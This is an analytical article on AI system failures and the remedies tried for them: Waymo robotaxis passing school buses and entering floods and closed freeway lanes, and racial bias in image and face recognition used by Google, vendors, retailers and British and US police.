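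A rough estimate from the district's tickets is that violations fell by about 70 per cent after the update. The district issued tickets for 19 violations in the roughly 12 and a half weeks to mid-November, or 1.5 a week. By early March the total had reached 25, with the 6 new violations spread over about 13 school weeks, or a little under 0.5 a week. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop this large would happen by chance less than once in 100 times.

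Waymo linked 12 citations to the regression. Even if all 12 were in Austin, at least 7 of the first 19 violations had some other cause, or nearly 0.6 a week. The rate after the update was similar. The numbers are small and the size of Waymo's Austin fleet may have changed, but the figures are consistent with the update having removed most or all of the regression and left the other causes largely unchanged.

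### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year nationwide. Austin had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and Hafezizadeh put the later figure at a little over 7,000. In mid-January the district put Waymo's total at 24. If Waymo's total and the later Austin figure cover the same period, Waymo's cars committed about 1 in 300 of the violations.

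Whether that is good depends on how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus. If they account for 1 in 100 of the vehicles that do, they are three times better than the average vehicle in Austin, but if they account for 1 in 1,000, they are more than three times worse. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo to say by 20 January how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither the agency nor the company appears to have published the number.

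Peña nevertheless said in January that he was confident the cars were "superior to human drivers" around school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He pointed to thousands of encounters a week and no collisions in the cases under investigation. The lack of collisions is reassuring but weak evidence, because most illegal passes by human drivers don't hit anyone either. Waymo also cites its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but that rate covers all its driving, very little of which is near a stopped bus.

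A fair comparison would also need a rate for human drivers on the same streets at the same times. Austin's bus cameras capture the vehicles that pass, but someone would have to count the ones that stop too. Waymo has at least attempted such a comparison, since its Safety Board looked at rates of human violations before deciding on the recall.

The district's police also objected that Waymo's cars didn't learn from tickets. Assistant chief Travis Pickford told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". That comparison is a little unfair, because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. The fleet encounters far more school buses than any one motorist does, so it has more chances to get a second ticket even if each car drives better than most people.

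Pickford still has a point about how the fleet learns. A ticket gives a human driver an immediate reason to be careful at the next bus. Waymo's cars will repeat a mistake until engineers change the software, which took weeks in this case. But a successful update corrects the whole fleet, while Austin has to teach its human drivers one at a time.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had found came after 17 November 2025, the day the last car received the software update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA plans to identify what caused these later incidents.

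*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026". The two statements can both be true, because a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation, especially where buses have no cameras. Even in Austin, nobody at the district knew about the pattern until officials went back through the video. The eight months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

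Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the update, but the incident rate could still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the repair ended. If there were 30 incidents in those two months and 40 in the following year, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 15 to just over 3. The real rates are unknown because NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents from the public and Waymo's mileage has also changed.

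NHTSA evidently knows of more incidents than the two school districts have reported. Austin and Atlanta had 25 cases before the update was complete and about 9 more by early March, so going by their cases alone, most incidents happened before the update was complete. NHTSA had asked Waymo for every incident the company knew of, with or without a citation, and defined incidents broadly enough to include passing a bus whose stop arm was only starting to extend.

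Whether NHTSA accepts the update as a fix will depend largely on how it defines the problem. The update may have worked if the problem is that cars move off to avoid blocking a priority vehicle. If the problem is that cars don't stay stopped for school buses, the update was at best a partial remedy, and the agency could press for a wider recall that covers the remaining causes. Parents in Austin presumably care most about whether the cars stay stopped, but they can't know how many buses the cars must pass correctly before anyone can call the problem fixed.

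The NTSB is separately investigating the January cases, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027. By September it had published nothing on the case since its preliminary account of 3 March. Investigators still have to establish why the assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the agency intends to issue recommendations.

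## Waymo on flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo refused to take its cars off Austin's roads while school buses were running. But when its cars drove into floodwater and closed freeway lanes in 2026, it restricted them first and worked on the software afterwards. Waymo imposed the first restrictions quickly, but its cars later entered more floods and more closed lanes. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

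### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report 26E026, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The report describes this as a defect that may cause cars on faster roads to slow but not stop when they detect such flooding.

The car had already detected the water, but its software needed a rule for what to do next, so more pictures of floods alone would not have fixed this fault. A car that stops for every large puddle on a 40 mph road in heavy rain will block traffic and may be hit from behind. A good rule therefore depends on judging how deep the water is. More data or another sensor might help with that, so the final fix could involve both redesign and more data.

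Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain through weather rules and map changes, which avoided the need to judge how deep the water was. It worked only if the company could predict where water would collect, and it did not cover slower streets.

Waymo's robotaxis drove into flooded streets again within weeks, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restriction was too narrow if those were slow streets; if they were fast roads, the weather rules or the maps did not cover them. Pausing service across a whole city is cruder but more reliable, because the company needs to know only that heavy rain is coming, not which roads will flood.

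Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy for floods by the end of November. That month, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) listed flooding as the latest thing automated vehicles had handled badly on California's roads, but did not describe a particular case.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first incursions in its freeway recall report happened in Phoenix. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started to review these events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. The report does not give the extent of this restriction or the date it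 ended.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into Bay Area freeway lanes under active construction. Either Waymo had lifted the April restriction by then or the restriction had never applied there. The Phoenix closures were planned, which suggested adding such closures to the maps in advance. The Bay Area needed a different fix because the cars there had failed to respond correctly to the cones in front of them.

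In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo car that drove through a freeway construction zone. He told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the car had gone through cones and swerved around huge trucks. Waymo gave two possible causes, failing to recognise the zone and ranking the hazards wrongly, and Slade's account is consistent with the second.

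On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and fixed the root causes. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the generation capable of driverless freeway driving. Between 16 and 29 June the company installed new software meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one.

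The remedy also made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Such help is less useful on a freeway than on a city street. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins points out that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed travels about 103 feet per second, so if an assistant takes five seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car will have gone more than 500 feet unless it has already slowed down. The new rule about reducing speed therefore mattered partly because it gave staff more time to help.

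### Back on the freeway

Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software. Passengers in at least some places seem to have waited longer for freeway rides. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and Barmann wrote the next day that Bay Area freeway rides would restart in the coming days. In September Waymo added freeway rides in Austin.

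Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in what is known as a traffic break. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. In a widely shared video of the encounter, an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

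The June remedy improved how Waymo's cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on any stretch of open freeway, so the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280. If so, Waymo had fixed the problem in the situation where it first noticed it, but not in a closely related one.

On 6 November, the day of the traffic break, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. The restriction itself failed, since it was still in force. As in the flood case, the company had to predict where the hazard would be and sometimes could not.

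| Restriction on freeway driving | How it ended | Next known incursions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026: limits of unstated extent | Waymo improved its handling of closures; date not stated | 7 cars on 18 May |
| 19 May: pause until Waymo had dealt with the causes | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June with new software | 8 incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November: less exposure to closed lanes | Wider restrictions replaced it on 11 November | 3 cars on 9 November |
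| 11 November: California's ban and Waymo's pause elsewhere | Still in force on 30 November | None reported by then |

The May pause kept the cars out of closed lanes while it lasted, but the software update that ended it is harder to judge. The 13 spring incursions occurred over 38 days, or about 2.4 a week, and the 11 autumn ones over 40 days, or about 1.9 a week. The improvement seems very small, but the cars may have driven much further in the autumn. Waymo has not published how many freeway miles they drove or how many closures they passed correctly in either period. The autumn count starts on 1 October, so it is also unclear whether any cars entered closed lanes over the summer.

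All 13 incursions in the spring happened on three days, and at least 6 of the 11 in the autumn happened on two. Because the cars share their software, there were fewer independent failures than incursions. The clustering also gives the company a chance to intervene, because one report of a car in a closed lane could be enough to reroute the rest of the fleet. But a car that does not recognise a closure will not report it, so the first warning may have to come from a passenger, the police or a road crew.

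### California's order

The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action for similar incidents in May.

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 allow the DMV to impose restrictions without suspending a permit. In 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permit. This time it could remove Waymo's cars from the roads where they were failing and let the rest of its service continue. Waymo said it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

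*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market on the same day. It could have continued them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. The wider pause was consistent with how the system works, since a fault in the shared software is just as likely to appear in Arizona as in California. The public learned of the order and the pause only on 17 November.

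Philip Koopman welcomed the order as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also expected it to hurt Waymo's business, mainly because robotaxis need freeways to get to airports. Passengers can reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, but the trip is slower. Longer routes could also raise the cost of a ride compared with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Such a restriction therefore gives the company a strong financial reason both to fix the fault and to declare it fixed too early.

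To have the order lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department will then review the corrections. It has not publicly set a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without error.

A demanding pass mark might require Waymo to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 100 of the closures they meet. By the rule of three, that would take about 300 different closures in a row without a mistake. Passing the same row of cones 300 times would show only that the cars can handle that one. Even then, a fleet that met 1,000 closures a month could enter up to 10 of them.

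Waymo can collect some of this evidence during the ban because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But a careful specialist will take over before the car reaches the cones, and engineers must then simulate what the car would have done. The DMV would have to decide how far to trust those simulations. It has some reason for caution, since whatever testing Waymo did before the June update did not prevent the autumn incursions.

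### Two more recalls

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and followed 11 incidents, in which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on the final one.

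The second recall concerns police officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company has not published details of the fix. If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, as the account suggests, training the model on more examples of hand signals would probably not be enough. The software would also have to keep following an instruction after the person who gave it was out of sight.

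The two recalls are easy to confuse. Hawkins told KJZZ on 23 November that Waymo had already sent its fleet an update for the problems that led to the freeway ban, and so might return to freeways sooner than expected. But Waymo said that only the hand-signal update was complete.

### Whether keeping the cars off freeways costs lives

Waymo claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries. If that is true on freeways, a ban could lead to more deaths by moving passengers into human-driven cars. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, agrees that the data show automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. But he saw the order as an opportunity to improve the technology, which he thinks often fails to account for context.

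The main peer-reviewed evidence for the safety claim provides little information about freeways. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96 per cent fewer that caused an injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Waymo did not do significantly worse than the human benchmarks in any of the 11 crash types.

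Their data ended in January 2025, about ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. The cars also showed the largest benefit in intersection crashes, which rarely happen on freeways. Waymo's newer figures include more miles, but most of those are probably still on city streets, since the company has offered freeway rides for only part of a year and in only five markets.

A crash rate also can't measure the failures that led to the ban. A car that drives between cones and past a road crew without touching anyone adds miles to Waymo's total but no crashes. Waymo's crash rate could therefore be accurate even if its cars endanger road workers, as the DMV says. The same applies to a car that drives through a flood without crashing.

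Raw crash counts are even less informative, because Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service and would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest. Land Line reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

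Whether the ban saves lives overall depends on how often an incursion would kill someone. A rough calculation of the threshold assumes that the ban moves 1 million freeway miles a week, or 52 million a year, from Waymo's cars to human drivers. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, those miles would involve about 0.57 deaths a year. If Waymo's cars would have had 90 per cent fewer deaths on open freeway, the ban causes about 0.5 extra deaths a year. The 11 incursions in 40 days are equivalent to about 100 a year, so the ban prevents more deaths than it causes if more than about 1 in 200 incursions would kill someone.

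Nobody knows whether the true risk is above or below 1 in 200. Eleven incursions without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 24 per cent, and most collisions are not fatal. The other assumptions are also uncertain. Human drivers have fewer deaths per mile on freeways than on other roads, which makes the ban less harmful than this estimate implies. But some of the displaced trips will use surface streets, where any driver encounters more intersections and pedestrians, which makes the ban more harmful.

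The calculation also adds together risks to different people. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and can weigh its record against the alternatives, but road workers behind cones haven't made that choice and depend on every driver to stay out of the closed lane. Many people would accept a slightly higher total risk to avoid imposing risk on workers, and regulators have good reason to take that preference seriously.

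The objection is stronger against a long ban than a short one. On these assumptions, a two-month ban would lead to less than 0.1 expected extra deaths, and the company may come back with a working fix. If the ban lasts for years after the cars have learned to avoid closed lanes, expected deaths keep rising while the ban no longer has any benefit. A narrower restriction, such as allowing freeway rides only when few lanes are closed, could also preserve most of the safety benefit. But Waymo's attempt to reduce its exposure to closed lanes failed after three days, so the DMV would need better evidence before accepting another partial limit.

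## Image and face recognition errors

Image recognition software assigns labels such as "dog" or "beach" to pictures. Face recognition software scores how alike two faces are, to help someone identify the person in a photo. Both have made harmful mistakes about people with dark skin, and developers and authorities have tried more data, restriction and redesign in response. Google blocked a label, several companies retrained on more varied faces, and courts and regulators changed what police officers and shop staff may do with a match.

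### The missing gorillas

In May 2015 Google launched Photos, an application that sorted users' pictures by content. Soon afterwards Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, found that the application had labelled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. He asked Google on Twitter what sample images it had used, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google apologised and removed the label. According to Business 2 Community, Google engineer Yonatan Zunger said the company was also working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

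The "gorilla" label was still missing from Google Photos when WIRED tested the app for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned no results. The journalists also uploaded 20 photos of chimps and gorillas, some of which turned up only under words such as "forest" and "jungle". Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked. When The New York Times repeated the exercise in 2023, those searches had stopped working too, so the restriction had grown over eight years.

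Most people lose little if they can't search for apes. Searches for people also worked badly. "African American" returned a photo of a grazing antelope, and "black man" returned black-and-white photos of men, according to DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it*.

Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people. The remedy this suggests, more data, would only make the mistake rarer. If each of the app's 500 million users stored 100 photos of people, and the improved software made this mistake once in 10 million photos, it would still happen 5,000 times. Google evidently judged even a few repeats intolerable, and only a block could guarantee none. The block also prevents outsiders from checking whether the recognition has improved.

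Blocking some labels does not prevent errors with others. In 2020, another Google image tool applied the label "gun" to an image of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Google apologised for that error as well.

### The companies that Gender Shades named

In AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, the researcher Deborah Raji gives two reasons why such errors reach the public. Development teams are mostly white and male, so they are unlikely to notice the errors, and companies had only just begun to set up formal tests.

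Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had published a test of this kind in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted the faces by sex and skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology for skin type. Existing test sets were about 80 to 86 per cent lighter-skinned, so a service could do badly on darker faces and still score well overall. The researchers then used the photos to test three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photo.

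Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding systems from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error, lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
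| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and these made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the audit. This suggests that public naming made companies act, although nobody knows whether Amazon and Kairos had been improving at their own pace. Microsoft nearly closed the gap in months, which shows that it was not an unavoidable result of photographing dark skin.

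The improvement cannot be credited to data alone, because the companies changed several things at once. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, and IBM described broader training data and a more capable model. Neither published results for its old model retrained on the new data, which would separate the effect of the data from that of the model. The companies also knew by then what the test looked like, and may have fitted their services to posed, well-lit portraits of politicians.

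Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person. It is, and a service could improve at the first without improving at the second. But both tasks depend on software that has learned to distinguish faces, and a company that had not checked gender guessing across skin types had probably not checked recognition very carefully either.

### A million faces from Flickr

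IBM also tried to supply more varied data to the whole field. In January 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photos with facial measurements, such as the distances between features, and estimates of skin colour, age and gender. The photos came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where photographers had published them under Creative Commons licences.

In March of that year, NBC News reported that neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had agreed to this use. A Creative Commons licence lets others copy a photo, but the photographer grants it, and the person photographed may never have heard of it. IBM offered to remove pictures on request but did not publish a list of the photos it had used, so people struggled to find out whether they were in the collection.

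Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting the geometry of someone's face. The law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If 10,000 people in IBM's collection of face photos lived in Illinois and each received one award, IBM would owe between $10 million and $50 million. Illinois residents sued IBM in 2020, and a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. Lawsuits against Amazon and Microsoft for obtaining the collection failed in 2022 because the companies had not used the photos mainly in Illinois.

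Developers most need training images of the people their face recognition systems serve worst, so careless collection harms those people first. Developers can ask permission when they need fewer people. Meta paid 3,011 people to appear in Casual Conversations, a 2021 collection of videos for testing. A few thousand people are enough to find a gap in accuracy between groups, but developers usually want far more faces to train a model.

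### How accurate the best systems are now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2019 it examined 189 of them and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, but several algorithms from China produced few false matches for East Asian faces. The makeup of the training data is a likely explanation, though NIST could not test this because it did not have that data.

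Facial recognition has since become much more accurate. *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, published in The Conversation in February 2026, reports that the top 16 algorithms in NIST's ranking miss fewer than 1 per cent of the people they should find, with false matches held at 0.3 per cent. It argues that the old worry about accuracy on non-white faces no longer applies to the systems used in Britain and the United States.

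That claim is too strong for Britain, where police still use an older algorithm whose error rates differ widely between groups. Even a leading algorithm makes mistakes when it is used often. British forces run more than 300,000 searches a year, and if half were for people missing from the database, a false match rate of 0.3 per cent would produce about 450 wrong suggestions a year.

### What officers and shops may do with a match

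After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, three companies restricted their sales of face recognition. IBM stopped offering general-purpose versions. Amazon barred police from using its service for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a national law regulated the technology. These restrictions had a limited effect because police bought most of their face recognition from other suppliers.

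Some critics reject face recognition at any level of accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long argued that it is too dangerous for police to use even if it makes no errors, a position Guariglia (2025) restates in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*. If the main worry is that the state can track everyone, a more accurate algorithm increases the danger.

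Other critics focus on what officers do after the software suggests a name. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters for a shop theft he had not committed. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. Police then put his picture in a photo lineup, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out.

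The lineup was close to worthless as independent confirmation. Face recognition searches millions of photos for the person who looks most like the suspect. If it finds an innocent lookalike, a witness who compares faces will probably choose the lookalike too. More accurate software finds the right person more often, but its mistakes are likely to be even more convincing.

In February 2023, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The city already limited face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, and this case fell within the limit. Officers had again used a photo lineup after a face recognition match, a faulty step that the restriction had left in place.

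The city settled with Williams in June 2024 and changed that step. Under the settlement, police may not:

- arrest anyone solely on the basis of a face recognition result, or of a result followed directly by a lineup;
- put someone in a lineup because of a match unless other reliable evidence links that person to the crime.

Officers must also train in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years. The terms redesign the officers' role but do not change the algorithm, so they should help even if the software never improves. They depend on detectives honestly recording what other evidence they had.

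The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, acted more strictly against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of theft. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy, loaded it with poor-quality images and gave staff little training. The system produced thousands of false matches, disproportionately in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In five days, it sent more than 900 alerts for one person in its database, from over 130 shops across the country. Staff followed customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

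The FTC's December 2023 order barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the photos and any algorithms built from them. To use such a system later, Rite Aid would first have to test it for errors and tell customers, and it would have to shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid had already stopped using face recognition three years before the order, and it closed its last shops in 2025, so the conditions for restarting were never tested.

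### One threshold on the British police database

British police use face recognition software to search about 19 million custody photos. An officer submits a still from a security camera or phone, and the software lists the most similar faces that score above a threshold. The Home Office, the interior ministry, supplies the algorithm, which is made by the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that a trained operator and an investigator must both check every possible match.

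The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm with photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody photos. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The rates in its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) convert to the following numbers per 1,000 searches.

| Threshold | People in the database whom it misses | False matches, all absent people | False matches, absent Black women | False matches, absent white men |
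|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 | 385 | 16 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 | 716 | 84 |

Lowering the threshold finds more of the right people but also produces more false matches, and the number of false matches added for each extra person found rises with each step. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more people per 1,000 and adds 25 false matches. The next step down finds 5 more and adds 104. Hospitals face the same trade-off when they choose the threshold for an alert.

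The threshold also determines whom the errors affect. At 0.80 the algorithm produced false matches in 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.1 per cent for white women. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but detection rates differed by race. The algorithm found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. A false match can lead police to an innocent person, while a missed match mostly helps the offender and harms the victim. With a high threshold, the errors are therefore still unequal but do less harm to innocent people.

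The person at risk from a false match is someone already in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the submitted photo. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly suggested if police submitted photos in proportion to recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people made up 25 per cent of the wrong top suggestions, compared with about 10 per cent of the arrests. For Asian people, the figures were 31 per cent and about 8 per cent.

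### The lost leads

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes internal documents showing that the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The council then lowered the threshold again, which Wilding and Boffey say happened the month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports the police inspectorate's later account, in which the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and reversed it later that month.

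The higher threshold removed possible matches from about 10,500 of the 25,000 searches run each month. The laboratory's results don't explain such a steep fall, since even the largest increase in its table, from 0.70 to 0.90, loses only about 8 per cent of correct matches. Most of the lost results may have been wrong. This is quite possible because the database is 100 times larger than the test one, and each extra face is another chance for a stranger to score highly. Alternatively, stills from security cameras may score much lower than the volunteers' sharp photos, in which case the higher threshold also discarded many correct matches.

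If the lost results were mostly wrong, the police gave up a real protection to get back thousands of useless suggestions, but if many were right, the higher threshold let offenders go unidentified. Police could have found out by following up a sample of the discarded matches, but they have published no such check. Two years later the inspectorate found that forces often lacked the information to tell how well they used face recognition. In London, humans still identified about 80 per cent of the suspects the Metropolitan Police named from images in 2024–25, according to figures in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026).

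The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office says that at the police setting the algorithm finds the right person, if present, in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not been told either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

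### Relying on the officer

With the threshold back down, protection against false matches depended on the officers who review them. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he said he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The force also admitted to him in writing that bias in the software may have contributed.

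The officers' check failed in the same way as the Detroit lineup, because they were looking at a face the software had chosen for its resemblance. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. A match is not legal evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it was or were unsure. By early December 2025 the police had reissued their guidance and training in response to the laboratory's findings, but nearly two-thirds of the database users who answered a Home Office survey could not recall any face recognition training in the past year.

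The inspectorate could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had led to any wrongful arrests, partly because of poor record-keeping. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complains that people could become suspects without any record of why, and that police are still using settings they know to be biased.

Police have sometimes chosen restriction instead. Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition, which scans passers-by in the street, because of concerns about accuracy and bias. It later revised its procedures and said it was confident about resuming. Searches of the national database have not been similarly paused.

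### A new algorithm, with a threshold of its own

The Home Office's main response is to replace the algorithm with one from another supplier, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Idemia algorithm on the same volunteers (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between the two gave no false matches and no missed matches in any group.

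Group differences are also much smaller when the threshold is too low. At a setting that gave false matches in 2 per cent of searches overall, the rate was 3.8 per cent for Black women and 1.1 per cent for white women, a difference that could be due to chance. The new algorithm is clearly better, and its good results do not depend only on a cautious setting. Idemia's improvement may come from more varied training data, a better model or both.

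By the rule of three, a perfect score on 401 people is still compatible with false matches for up to about 1 in 130 people, even with a database as small as the one tested. The volunteers posed for clear photos, whereas a burglar on a security camera may be blurred, shadowed or looking away. On such images, the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect matches could shrink or vanish, and police would again have to choose between missing suspects and accepting false matches.

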